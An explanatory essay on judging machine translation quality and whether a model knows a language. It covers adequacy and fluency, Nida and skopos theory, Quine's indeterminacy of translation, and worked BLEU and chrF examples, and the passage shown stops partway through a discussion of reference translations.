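# What counts as a good translation, and how to tell whether a model has learned a language

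## What translation quality and knowing a language could mean

Machine translation uses computers to translate text from one language into another. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, first with hand-written rules, then with statistics from translated documents, and now mostly with neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers need a standard of good translation to tell whether a new system is better than the last one, and people who depend on translations they cannot check need one to decide whether to trust them. Linguists, translators and engineers have proposed several standards but have not agreed on one. Language models have led to a further dispute about what a model must be able to do before anyone can fairly say that it has learned a language.

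Even for a very short sentence, a translation that suits one reader can fail another. The literary translator Daniel Hahn gives the example of the French question "T'es fatigué, toi?" in an article that Victoria Livingstone summarises and the blog languagehat (2025) quotes in *More on AI Translation*. "Are you tired?" conveys the question but doesn't show that the tired person is male, which the French indicates by spelling *fatigué* without a final *e*. It also loses the familiar *toi*, which marks a change between characters who had spoken more formally until then. Modern English has no familiar pronoun, so a translator who wants to keep that change has to show it another way, perhaps with the casual phrasing of "You tired, then?". A subtitler with a second of screen time might do best with "Tired?", and a student of French might do best with a clumsy word-for-word version and a note on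 the pronoun.

In this example, French is the source language and English is the target language. The texts themselves are also called the source and the target. A reference translation, or reference, is a translation, usually by a person, that an evaluator compares with a system's output. An evaluator who uses "Are you tired?" as the reference will find "You tired, then?" slightly off, although it may be the right translation for the novel.

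### Adequacy and fluency

Adequacy is how much of the source's meaning a translation conveys. Fluency is how well the translation reads as text in the target language, whatever the source said. Suppose the source is a French road notice, "Le pont est fermé aux camions jusqu'à lundi", and the reference translation is "The bridge is closed to trucks until Monday". One system produces "The bridge is closed to trucks until Sunday", which is fluent but gives the wrong day. Another produces "Bridge he is closed at the trucks until Monday", which conveys the right day in bad English. The second translation is more useful to a truck driver, but a driver who knows no French would probably trust the first, since nothing in it looks wrong.

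*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) traces the distinction to the ALPAC report of 1966, an American review of machine translation that considered "fidelity" and "intelligibility", and to evaluations in the early 1990s by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which used the present names. The Linguistic Data Consortium later wrote a five-point scale for each quality, for the yearly evaluations run by NIST, the US standards institute. According to *Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods* (2016), raters using the adequacy scale judged how much of the meaning in the *reference* also appeared in the output. Raters therefore need to read only the target language, but the score depends on what the reference translator chose to keep or drop.

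Adequacy and fluency have no accepted formal definitions, so Flamich and colleagues propose a counterpart to each. Accuracy, their counterpart to adequacy, is the average score a metric gives a system's outputs when it compares them with the source, a reference or both. Naturalness is how close the system's outputs, taken together, are to text that people originally wrote in the target language. A system is perfectly natural if no critic could reliably tell its output from such text. A program that ignored its input and printed random sentences from a good English corpus would therefore be perfectly natural, though useless for translation.

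From these definitions, Flamich and colleagues prove a trade-off. Let A(N) be the best accuracy any system can reach while keeping its naturalness at N or above. Raising N can only exclude systems, so A(N) either falls or stays level. It stays level throughout only if the most accurate system can also be perfectly natural, which they argue would take a coincidence. The most accurate system's output depends on the source language, but they hold that natural English is the same whether the source was German or Japanese. Under a mild condition on how closeness is measured, the last gains in either quality also require the largest losses in the other. In their example, "My teacher is nice" is a natural translation of the German "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" includes this but sounds odd.

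The result depends on the premise about natural English, which the paper defends as a principle but does not derive. The result also does not apply to every sentence, and the paper accepts that many individual translations are both accurate and natural. The proof does not show how large the effect is, though the paper predicts a slight effect between close relatives such as Spanish and Catalan and a larger one between German and Japanese. Still, anyone who combines adequacy and fluency into one number has to decide how to weight them, and the source text does not determine the weights.

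### Equivalence and purpose

Translation scholars were arguing about that decision long before there were systems to score. Eugene Nida's account, one of the best known, grew out of his work organising Bible translation and training translators in the field, who were often inexperienced (Munday, 2016, *Introducing Translation Studies*). *Principles of Correspondence* (Nida, 1964) starts from the claim that no two languages match exactly, so a translator can only look for the closest equivalent. It distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Formal equivalence keeps as close as possible to the form and content of the source, translating poetry as poetry, nouns as nouns, and a key term with the same word each time. Dynamic equivalence aims for new readers to relate to the translation as the first readers related to the original. Where Paul tells the Romans to greet one another with a "holy kiss",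 a formal translation keeps the kiss and adds a footnote about ancient greetings, while J. B. Phillips's English version has "a hearty handshake all around".

Nida thought opinion was moving towards dynamic equivalence, but he did not think this let translators rewrite freely, and he wanted the source's meaning and intent to remain clear. He went further in *Criteria to be Used in Judging Translations*, from the same year, where he calls accuracy "meaningless" apart from what the intended readers understand, so the same wording can be accurate for one group and inaccurate for another. He expected the question "Is this a good translation?" always to have several valid answers, because there are many factors and people can weight them differently.

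Skopos theory goes further and bases decisions about how to translate on the purpose of the translation. *Skopos* is Greek for aim, and the German scholar Hans Vermeer made it a technical term. *A tale of two Skopos theories* traces the idea from his lecture at Mainz in 1976–77 through a 1978 article to a 1984 book with Katharina Reiss. Schäffner, in *Skopos theory*, sets out three rules in order of priority. First, the purpose of the target text determines how to translate. Second, the result must be coherent for its intended users, given their knowledge and situation. Third, once the translator has met those two demands, some relation to the source text must remain. Close imitation of the source is one of many possible purposes. In a 1989 essay, reprinted in *The Translation Studies Reader* (Venuti, 2012), Vermeer concludes that no source text has a single correct or best translation, and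 that every commission should therefore include a statement of purpose, even if only an implicit one.

This may make translation too easy to get right. Livingstone describes a televised notice that began "Imagine water pollution as rubber duckies", over a picture of thousands of yellow ducks. Her Mexican colleague found the literal *patito de hule* bizarre as the central image, because the toy is an American icon, and as Livingstone remembers it they settled on *juguetes*, "toys". On Vermeer's view that may well be the better translation, since the notice is meant to make people think about water. Werner Koller, one of the critics Schäffner discusses, argued that translation proper must be judged against the source text whatever the purpose, and that past some point the translator is adapting. Andrew Chesterman made a narrower objection, that a translation can serve its purpose and still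 be poor in its words, syntax or style. Defenders reply that critics who compare isolated wordings have taken the texts out of the situations they were made for. That is a better reply to Koller than to Chesterman, whose objection still applies when a translation is judged in its situation. In *Skopos theory*, a later assessment with the same title as Schäffner's entry, Chesterman also questions whether the theory describes what translators do or prescribes what they should do.

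None of these accounts gives a test that a program could run on a source text and an output. Even with formal equivalence, which looks the most mechanical, somebody has to judge how literal to be, because rigid word-for-word consistency, as Nida points out, produces nearly meaningless strings of words. Dynamic equivalence involves comparing the responses of two sets of readers, and Nida concedes that nobody can always be sure how the original audience responded. Applying skopos theory requires knowing the commission, which usually appears in neither text. A developer can write the purpose down and ask a language model to judge the output against it, but then someone has to find out whether the model judges well, which again requires a way to tell good translations from bad ones. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a deeper doubt about whether the evidence could ever determine a single correct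 translation.

### Knowing a language

A translation can be good by luck, or because the translator had seen that sentence before. Saying that someone knows a language is a claim about how they would handle sentences they haven't met yet. Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) separates competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge. Linguists can observe only performance and must infer competence from it, but performance also depends on memory, attention and tiredness. Most English speakers get lost in "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", though it repeats a construction they easily understand in "The rat the cat bit died". Getting lost there is weak evidence against their competence. Conversely, a tourist who has memorised one flawless question in Hungarian has shown very little competence in the language.

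The tests given to language models all measure performance, but they measure different kinds. A speaker of a language may fail any of them for reasons that have little to do with the language, and a non-speaker may pass. Translation requires two languages and skill in moving between them. A person who speaks only one language knows it completely but cannot translate it, while a scholar with a dictionary and a grammar book can translate from a language without being able to speak it. Judging whether a sentence is grammatical requires only one language, but a subject can do it well with little idea of what the sentences mean. Holding a conversation requires understanding meaning, timing and some grasp of what the other person wants, though stock phrases can be enough for much of a short one. A well-informed reader can answer many questions about a passage without reading it, so such questions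 test understanding less directly than they seem to.

The way language models learn makes the inference even harder. Developers split a huge collection of text into words or parts of words, and train a neural network to predict each piece from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the pieces that actually came next more probable. Nobody supplies a grammar or tells the network what the words refer to. Further training on examples and ratings then makes it follow instructions. Its ability to translate comes partly from parallel text in the collection, meaning the same content in two languages. So when a model translates a sentence correctly, it may have generalised from other sentences, or that sentence and its translation may have been in its training data, which researchers call contamination. Whether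 a network has anything that should be called competence is disputed, but the practical question, as with the tourist, is how well it would do on something new.

A low-resource language has little digital text, few translations into other languages, or both, so a model has little to learn from. Even a language with millions of speakers can be low-resource. Evaluation is also harder, because a language with little translated text usually has few reference translations, and often few people whom an evaluator can hire to judge the output.

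### Metrics, and what they stand in for

Human judgment is slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations. Older metrics count the words or letters that the output shares with a reference, and BLEU is the most famous of these. Newer metrics are neural networks trained to predict the scores people would give. Some metrics, called reference-free metrics or quality estimation, use only the source and the output.

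To choose among metrics, researchers need to test the metrics themselves. In this test, called meta-evaluation, they collect translations from a set of systems, have both people and the metric score them, and measure how well the scores agree. A simple measure of agreement is the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the human judges. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, explain how much the result depends on which systems are in the set. For example, if annotators give three systems 1, 5 and 9 penalty points for adequacy errors and 2, 3 and 2 for fluency errors, the totals are 3, 8 and 11, the same order as for adequacy alone. A metric that tracked adequacy and ignored fluency would then get every pair right. Shayegh and Kazemi measure this tilt toward adequacy as the variance of the adequacy scores divided by the sum of the adequacy and fluency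 variances. The result here is about 0.98, where 0.5 would be an even balance.

Real evaluations also lean towards adequacy. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main yearly comparison of systems and metrics, and *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that its meta-evaluations favoured adequacy because of the systems they happened to include. Most popular metrics leaned the same way. Shayegh and Kazemi doubt that this is simply a bias to remove, since nobody knows what a representative set of systems would look like. They instead reweight the systems to reach whatever balance of adequacy and fluency the user asks for. This seems right, but the user still has to choose the balance, and a hospital would have reason to choose a different one from a publisher of novels.

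A *criterion* is what makes a translation good, such as having the same meaning as the source, having the same effect as the original, or doing the job the client wanted. A *proxy* is something an evaluator can measure in place of the criterion. In the bridge example, a reasonable criterion is that drivers turn up on the right day, and a crude proxy is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference. "The bridge is closed to trucks until Sunday" scores seven out of eight. "Trucks cannot cross the bridge before Monday", which is correct and reads well, scores four out of seven.

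Better proxies make this mistake less often, but they are still proxies. Flamich and colleagues note that at WMT 2024, the systems that scored best on neural metrics were not the ones human raters liked best. Human ratings are the usual check on a metric, but they are also a proxy, because a rater who has a five-point scale and a reference but doesn't know who the translation is for can't tell whether it serves its reader.

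## Quine's field linguist: does the evidence fix a correct translation?

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist trying to translate a language that has no known relatives and that no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. Quine calls this task radical translation. He grants that linguists hardly ever face it in so pure a form, since they can usually find a chain of people who each know a neighbouring language. But the extreme case shows that the evidence for a translation is what happens around the speakers and what they say and do in response.

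### What the linguist can learn by asking

The linguist has to try out sentences as questions as well as listen to what people say. Suppose three sentences of the language mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Speakers volunteer them one at a time, so listening alone never shows that someone who said "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal". To use questions, the linguist has to recognise yes and no. Gestures are unreliable, and Quine notes that Turkish ones are nearly the reverse of English ones. If the usual answers are "Evet" and "Yok", the linguist can repeat people's own remarks back to them and see which word follows. That word is probably "yes", though the linguist may have to drop the guess if later work goes badly.

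The linguist now asks "Gavagai?" in many situations. From the answers, Quine builds a substitute for meaning that refers only to behaviour. The affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, is the class of stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it. A stimulation is a pattern of light on the eye, together with whatever reaches the other senses, so a convincing dummy rabbit counts the same as a live one. A stimulation prompts assent if the speaker would say no after some other stimulation and then yes after this one. This condition excludes stimulations that make no difference to the answer, as when a speaker who knows of a hunt says yes all day to "Someone is away tracking a giraffe", whatever is in view. The negative stimulus meaning is defined in the same way with yes and no swapped, and the stimulus meaning is the affirmative and negative meanings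 together. "Rabbit" is a good translation of "Gavagai" if the two have roughly the same stimulus meaning.

Speakers' answers to "Gavagai?" and "Rabbit?" will match only roughly, because people also use what they already know. Quine imagines a local fly that keeps close to rabbits. A speaker who sees the fly above some moving grass says yes to "Gavagai?", while the linguist sees only a fly and some grass. If everyone in the community knows about the fly, no experiment can separate this knowledge from knowledge of the word. "Red" depends very little on such background, so speakers nearly always agree about it. Quine calls sentences like this observation sentences. "Bachelor" depends heavily on background, because the faces that prompt a yes are those of the speaker's own unmarried acquaintances. Its stimulus meaning is therefore useless to a translator.

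The linguist can translate observation sentences with only the ordinary uncertainty of generalising from samples. The linguist can also translate words for "not", "and" and "or". For example, a construction expresses negation if it turns any short sentence that people assent to into one they dissent from, and vice versa. The linguist can discover that everybody accepts a certain sentence whatever happens, or that one speaker treats two sentences alike under every stimulation, but can't translate the sentences from either discovery. A linguist who stays long enough to become bilingual can also translate "Bachelor", by noticing when they would assent in each language.

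The linguist still can't translate most of the language, including nearly everything people say about the past, the law or the gods. To translate the rest, the linguist cuts utterances into recurring pieces and equates these with English words and constructions, such as plural endings or "is the same as". Quine calls these equations analytical hypotheses. They have to agree with the translations already made, and sentences that all local speakers accept should be translated as sentences that all English speakers accept. The linguist can break the second rule in places to keep the system simple, for example by translating a firm local belief as "All rabbits are men reincarnate". The finished dictionary and grammar, which Quine calls a manual, provide a translation for every possible sentence, but most of these translations can't be checked independently.

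### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

As a whole sentence, "Gavagai" reports a rabbit, but as a word inside longer sentences, *gavagai* might apply to whole rabbits, to undetached rabbit parts (ears and feet still on the animal), or to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life). Wherever one of these is present, the others are too, so the same stimulations prompt assent on every reading. Nobody can point to a rabbit without also pointing to a part and a stage. Philosophers call this indeterminacy the inscrutability of reference.

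Asking whether two things are the same doesn't settle whether *gavagai* means "rabbit" or "rabbit stage". Suppose the linguist points to a rabbit at dawn and to the same rabbit at noon, and asks whether this *gavagai* is *tol* that *gavagai*, where *tol* is an invented word that the linguist translates as "the same as". The informant says yes. The dawn and noon stages are different, so *gavagai* seems to mean "rabbit". But a rival linguist can translate *gavagai* as "rabbit stage" and *tol* as "a stage of the same animal as", and the informant's answer is still true. If they point to two different rabbits, the informant says no, which is also true on both translations. The rival has to change both words together, because changing *gavagai* alone would make the informant wrong about the dawn and noon rabbit. The rival also has to reinterpret number words, so that when the informant counts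 two *gavagai* in a morning, the count is of the animals that the stages belong to.

Gareth Evans, in "Identity and Predication" (1975), looked at ordinary description instead of sameness. Speakers looking at a brown rabbit with one white foot will say no to "White gavagai?", although a white rabbit part is visible. Someone who thinks that *gavagai* means "rabbit part" can reply that the local word for white really means "part of a white animal". But speakers will presumably agree that the foot is a white foot, though it isn't part of a white animal. The word for white must then mean one thing beside *gavagai* and another beside the word for foot. Evans held that a theory of meaning should explain how speakers put words together, and that taking *gavagai* to apply to whole rabbits explains when they accept "white gavagai".

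This works well against rabbit parts, but Quine later found a more general method, which Peter Hylton and Gary Kemp describe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* (2010, revised 2023). A proxy function pairs each object with another object, and the translator adjusts every predicate to match. Quine's example pairs each physical object with all of space and time outside it. "Rabbit" then applies to everything-outside-a-rabbit, and "white" to everything-outside-a-white-thing. The white foot is not a problem for this method, because "white" has the same reading in every sentence, and each sentence is true in the same cases as before. Evans can still object that nobody could use this reading without first finding the rabbit. That is a good reason to prefer the ordinary manual, but Quine would call it a reason of convenience, not evidence about what speakers refer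 to.

In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970), Quine cites Japanese counting words as a clear case, from a real language, of words that can be translated in more than one way. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes his fuller discussion of them. In *go-tō no ushi*, "five oxen", *go* is "five" and *tō* is a word for counting large animals. One can treat *go-tō* as the form that "five" takes with animals and *ushi* as "ox", or treat *ushi* as a mass word like "cattle" and *tō* as "head of". The choice matters little when translating whole sentences, because the changes cancel out, and a farmer would get the same delivery by ordering five oxen or five head of cattle.

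### Manuals that disagree about whole sentences

Quine's stronger thesis is that rival translation manuals could each fit everything speakers are disposed to say, under every possible stimulation, and still give incompatible English translations of countless whole sentences. One translation could be true and the other false, so long as no stimulation would lead speakers to accept either. Quine adds that no fact would make one manual right and the other wrong. Hylton and Kemp call this holophrastic indeterminacy, to distinguish it from the inscrutability of reference. It also differs from the choice among versions of "T'es fatigué, toi?", which suit different readers but agree on what the speaker asked. A statement of purpose helps a translator choose among those versions, but it need not help with Quine's manuals.

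Nobody has produced a pair of such manuals for a natural language. Quine says this is because linguists would have to translate a whole language again when they already know it through the first translation. The nearest thing to an example, which Quine credits to Gilbert Harman, comes from arithmetic. Mathematicians can define numbers as sets in more than one way. John von Neumann made each number the set of all smaller numbers, so 3 is a member of 5. Ernst Zermelo made each number the set containing only the number before it, so the only member of 5 is 4. "3 is a member of 5" is therefore true if translated into set theory using von Neumann's definition and false using Zermelo's. But Harman recognised that the sentence is nonsense outside set theory, so the example doesn't show much about ordinary speech.

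Noam Chomsky replied in "Quine's Empirical Assumptions" (1969) that this problem is not unique to translation. Any interesting theory goes beyond its evidence, so other theories will always fit the same data. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and physicists don't conclude from it that there are no facts about electrons. McGinn defends the same position in *Determinacy of Translation*. Nobody expects the next electron physicists observe to have a positive charge, and McGinn finds it at least as far-fetched that people use "rabbit" for undetached rabbit parts.

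In his 1970 paper, Quine imagines translating a foreign physicist. Theories A and B contradict each other but fit every possible observation, and we have adopted A. We can translate the physicist's observation sentences and then, with about equally roundabout rules, translate the rest as either theory A or theory B. New experiments won't decide between the translations, because A and B fit all the same results. Questioning the physicist won't help either, since we can translate the answers both ways too. The translation is still open even after we have settled our own physics, which is why Quine calls indeterminacy of translation "additional" to underdetermination of theory. In *Theories and Things* (1981), he argued that both translation manuals are compatible with the same arrangement of elementary particles, so no fact makes one of them the correct one.

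This shows how translation could be worse off than physics, but not that it is. Hylton and Kemp point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a manual has to preserve links among sentences as well as links to observation. Someone who accepts one theoretical sentence is more likely to accept certain others, and a manual that attributed B might not reproduce that pattern. Quine asks readers to imagine that both manuals work, and he later called the thesis a "conjecture". Dolan (1967) had already argued in the journal *Mechanical Translation* that indeterminacy doesn't follow from Quine's own analysis of translation.

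Chomsky could also hope that psychology or brain science would one day decide between the manuals. Quine's answer to a similar suggestion is that a bilingual's brain would contain only that person's own way of matching sentences. Another bilingual could match them differently and still speak both languages just as the first does. This is a fair point about people who translate, but it is less convincing about someone who speaks only one language, because that person's brain might handle sentences about rabbits in a way that fits one manual better.

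The 1970 argument also commits readers to indeterminacy of translation only for the parts of physics they think observation leaves open. If they think that is only the most theoretical part, they have to accept indeterminacy only there. Quine himself thought that observation leaves open even ordinary statements about ordinary objects, but he didn't try to prove this in that paper.

### Charity and other constraints

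Donald Davidson, who had commented on drafts of *Word and Object*, reworked the problem in "Radical Interpretation" (1973). His interpreter builds a theory of when each sentence is true, instead of pairing sentences with sentences. The theory might say that "Gavagai" is true at a given place and time if and only if a rabbit is nearby. The evidence is which sentences people hold true, and in what circumstances. But what people hold true depends on both what the sentences mean and what the people believe, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's interpreter therefore follows the principle of charity, preferring the theory on which speakers are right, as the interpreter sees it, as often as is plausible. Quine had used a weaker version, mainly for logic, and blamed the translation if it had people calmly asserting "p and not p". Davidson extended charity to people's beliefs in general.

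Charity rules out many manuals, but it doesn't show which theory the foreign physicist holds. An interpreter who accepts A should attribute A to the physicist, while one who accepts B should attribute B on the same evidence. It can also be unclear how to apply charity. Quine mentions islanders who are said to speak of pelicans as their half-brothers. A charitable translator might write "half-brother or totem associate", which would make what they say true. Quine sees no need for that. With either wording, the observable difference is that the islanders have one short sentence for both half-brothers and pelicans, and English doesn't.

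Davidson accepted that the principle of charity would still allow more than one theory of what a speaker means. He compared choosing between these theories to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which use different numbers to express the same temperature. Indeterminacy would be harmless if the theories all differed only in this way, but Davidson had no proof that they do.

In a 1974 paper also called "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a person, Karl, and must work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis listed six constraints on the answer, including that Karl's beliefs should be reasonable given his experience, that his beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does, and that the meanings of his sentences should depend on their parts in a fairly simple way. In papers from 1983 and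 1984, he added that words tend to refer to more natural kinds of things, which favours rabbits over everything-outside-a-rabbit. He thought that a proof that all the known constraints allowed two perfect solutions would show only that some constraint was still missing. He made an exception for solutions that differ in the meanings they assign to the parts of sentences, which leaves room for some inscrutability of reference.

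Lewis called this his credo, and it is more a statement of confidence than an argument. Quine had already considered one such constraint, taking short words to refer to conspicuous whole objects. He thought it a sensible rule for linguists to follow, but not a law about speakers. For Lewis, having beliefs and meaning something by one's words just is fitting constraints like these, so a translation manual that breaks them badly is false, while for Quine it may only be awkward to use. More fieldwork wouldn't settle this, since Lewis and Quine could agree on everything the informant would ever say.

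### What an evaluator could still call wrong

If Quine is right about whole sentences, an evaluator can still reject many translations. "Sunday" for *lundi* is a mistake because it doesn't fit what French speakers say on Mondays. But a translation of a sentence less directly tied to observation would be right or wrong only relative to a translation manual. This would rarely matter between French and English, because generations of bilinguals have settled on one manual. Still, a reference translation would be correct only under that manual, and a translation that conflicted with it could come from another manual that fits the speakers' behavior equally well.

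The evaluator would also have to be careful about scoring sentences one at a time. Each manual's translations of some sentences compensate for its translations of others, so a text that mixed the two manuals could be wrong even if every sentence was acceptable under one of them. The remaining standard would be one from Quine's later work, which Hylton and Kemp quote in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: whether conversation goes smoothly, people's reactions are often predictable, and what the speakers seem to say is coherent and plausible. Where there are no bilingual speakers, as in attempts to translate whale communication, the evaluator doesn't even have a settled manual to compare against.

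If translation is merely underdetermined by the evidence, each sentence has a meaning, but we may not be able to tell what it is. Two judges who give incompatible accounts of what a speaker meant can't both be right, and more evidence is worth collecting. If the available evidence doesn't settle the question, the evaluator should report that the answer is uncertain, not that both translations are correct. Inscrutability of reference alone wouldn't change any sentence's score.

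In *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, Bostrom treats indeterminacy as a matter of degree and thinks the degree is probably not very high. That seems reasonable as long as nobody can show two working translation manuals that disagree. But underdetermination alone is a problem for anyone who tests a translator mostly on sentences about visible things, which are the easiest to check. A manual could get "Rabbit" and "It is raining" right every time and still be badly wrong about marriage, debt or religion.

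## BLEU: scoring a translation by its overlap with a reference

Developers of translation systems have mostly set Quine's doubts aside and treated a competent human translation as correct. In the early 2000s, a research group might change its system every day and want to know whether each change had helped. Human ratings were too slow for this, and each new version would produce different sentences to rate. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM proposed a faster, cheaper substitute in *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation*. The name stands for "bilingual evaluation understudy", since they meant the score to stand in for human judges. They assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one, and they measured closeness by counting shared words and phrases.

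### How the score works

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the program computes the n-gram precision, pₙ, which is the fraction of n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference. It credits each n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, a limit that Papineni and colleagues called clipping. Without clipping, the output "the the the the" would have a p₁ of 1 against any reference that contains "the". If the reference contains "the" twice, clipping lowers p₁ to 2/4.

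Precision alone would favour very short outputs made of safe words, so there is also a brevity penalty, BP. If the output has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions times the penalty:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

It runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

Suppose the reference is "The committee rejected the proposal at its meeting yesterday". Candidate A is "The committee accepted the proposal at its meeting yesterday", which has one wrong word that reverses the meaning. Candidate B is "Yesterday the panel turned down the plan when it met", which is accurate. Candidate C is a fragment, "The proposal at its meeting yesterday". With case ignored, they score as follows.

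| Candidate | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 1 | 0.66 |
| B (right) | 3/10 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 1 | 0 |
| C (fragment) | 6/6 | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

B shares only "yesterday" and two uses of "the" with the reference. It has no matching pair of consecutive words, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero.

Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole test sets, not single sentences. The program adds up the matches across the set before it computes the four precisions, so one sentence without matches no longer brings the score to zero. Suppose the test set has one more nine-word sentence, and both systems translate it exactly as the reference does. The system that produced A now scores 0.84, and the one that produced B scores 0.50. Over thousands of sentences, luck with wording should even out between two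 systems that choose their words similarly, but a system that habitually stays closer to the reference translator's phrasing will keep an advantage.

Using several references helps more directly, because an n-gram can then match any of them. If a second translator had written "The panel turned down the plan when it met yesterday", B would score 0.90 and A would still score 0.66. B would then correctly rank above A, but only because the second translator happened to choose B's words. "Committee members voted against it yesterday" would still score 0. A's score stays high because BLEU penalizes "accepted" no more than any other unmatched word, however many correct references are added. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) point out that researchers commonly used BLEU on single sentences and with one reference, which was all that WMT supplied.

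### The first validation and the first counterexamples

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on English translations of Chinese news by three commercial systems and two human translators. Ten judges who knew only English and ten who also knew Chinese rated a sample of sentences from 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English-only judges and 0.96 for the bilingual judges. These correlations are high, but they are based on five data points, and the commercial systems of the time were so much worse than the human translators that any measure that scored human translations above machine translations would have correlated well.

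BLEU soon became the standard score in the field, and developers began to tune their systems to maximise it. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that researchers were relying on it too much. They first counted how many different outputs get the same score. Cutting an output wherever two neighbouring words do not form a matching pair leaves pieces that can be shuffled without losing any match. An output of k words with b matching pairs has k − b pieces, and so at least (k − b)! orderings that score about as well. Candidate A has 9 words and 6 matching pairs, which makes three pieces and six orderings. One of the six, "The proposal at its meeting yesterday accepted the committee", also scores 0.66.

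Their example was an 18-word output from the 2005 NIST evaluation, which began "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". Ten of its adjacent word pairs matched its four references. Keeping those pairs together leaves 8 blocks, so there are at least 8!, or 40,320, ways to reorder the sentence without lowering its score. For some sentences in the same evaluation, the number was above 10⁷³. A word without a match can also be replaced by any other unmatched word without changing the score, so "when" and "taken" could have been "black" and "helicopters". The count falls as translations get closer to a reference. Translation systems don't shuffle their sentences at random, so the argument shows how much translations with equal scores can differ in quality, not how much they usually do.

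Callison-Burch and colleagues looked for evidence from real systems in the Arabic–English part of the same NIST evaluation. Human judges ranked one of the seven entries first, while BLEU ranked it sixth. Where the reference said that Iran's foreign minister "would boycott" a conference, this entry said he "will not attend", which means the same but shares no words with "would boycott". The system that BLEU ranked second left out the boycott and wrote of the minister's "statements to the conference". Its translation had slightly more matching words and word pairs, but the judges gave it 3 and 2 out of 5 for adequacy, compared with 5 and 4 for the entry they ranked first.

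The entry was unusual because English speakers who knew no Arabic had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and then edited the result. (Callison-Burch had written its system description, so he had some stake in the case.) The other six were statistical systems of one type, and most had been tuned for BLEU. Among those six, BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in adequacy ratings and 74% in fluency ratings. With this entry included, the figures dropped to 14% and 0.2%.

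They found the same thing with Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules. They compared it with two statistical systems trained on French and English proceedings of the European Parliament. The one trained on only 1/64 of the data scored slightly above Systran on BLEU. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and they rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score would suggest. Part of the gap may come from the test, which also used parliamentary proceedings. Unlike Systran, the statistical systems had learned Parliament's stock phrases from the same kind of text as the references.

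Callison-Burch and colleagues still considered BLEU suitable for tracking changes to one system, comparing systems of similar design, and tuning, but not for comparing systems that work in very different ways. They also suggested revisiting ideas that researchers had dropped because they hadn't raised BLEU scores, such as adding syntax to statistical systems.

### Counting characters instead of words

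BLEU has a particular problem with languages that build long words out of many parts. In Turkish, *evlerimizde* means "in our houses" and *evlerimizden* means "from our houses". If the reference has one and the output has the other, BLEU gives no credit for the word, just as it would for an unrelated one. This happens to nearly right words more often when a language's word forms are longer and more varied.

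Maja Popović's chrF, from 2015, counts runs of characters instead. The program computes precision for runs of one to six characters and takes the plain average, P. It does the same for recall, R, which is the share of the reference's character runs that also appear in the output. Then

chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

where β sets how much more recall counts than precision. The usual value is 2. Because recall is already part of the formula, an output that leaves things out loses points without a separate brevity penalty. For the two Turkish words, all nine three-character runs in *evlerimizde* also occur in *evlerimizden*, which has ten, so the precision is 9/9 and the recall 9/10. That is fairer than zero, though arguably too generous, since "in" and "from" are not the same.

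For the committee sentences, chrF is about 0.85 for A and 0.26 for B, ignoring case and spaces. B no longer scores zero, but much of its score comes from single letters, which any two English sentences share. A, the wrong translation, still scores much higher.

Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, compared chrF with a similar score based on words, using WMT data from 2015 and 2016 for six languages into English and for English into Russian. The two scores were similar for poor translations, but the word score was often far too low for translations that people had rated highly. On average, the correlation with human ratings of single sentences was 0.526 for the word score and 0.574 for chrF. chrF++, which adds single words and pairs of words to chrF's character runs, reached 0.585, a small gain. For Russian, the only target language in the test with very rich word forms, adding single words alone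 did slightly better. For Chinese, which has no spaces between words, Popović used only plain chrF.

### How the style of the reference changes the score

All these scores depend on one translator's choices, and translators share habits. They tend to keep the word order and sentence structure of the source, so translated German reads a little differently from German written from scratch. Researchers call this style translationese. If the references are in translationese, a system that writes the same way will match them more often than one that writes natural German.

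Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tested how much this matters, using 22 systems that had translated English news into German for WMT in 2019. They had professional linguists paraphrase the official references. The linguists changed very little when asked just for a paraphrase, so they were then asked to change as much as possible without changing the meaning. In one headline, the bells of St. Martin's fall silent as churches in Harlem struggle. The official translation followed the English clause by clause, while one paraphrase began with the problems of Harlem's churches, which "let the bells fall silent".

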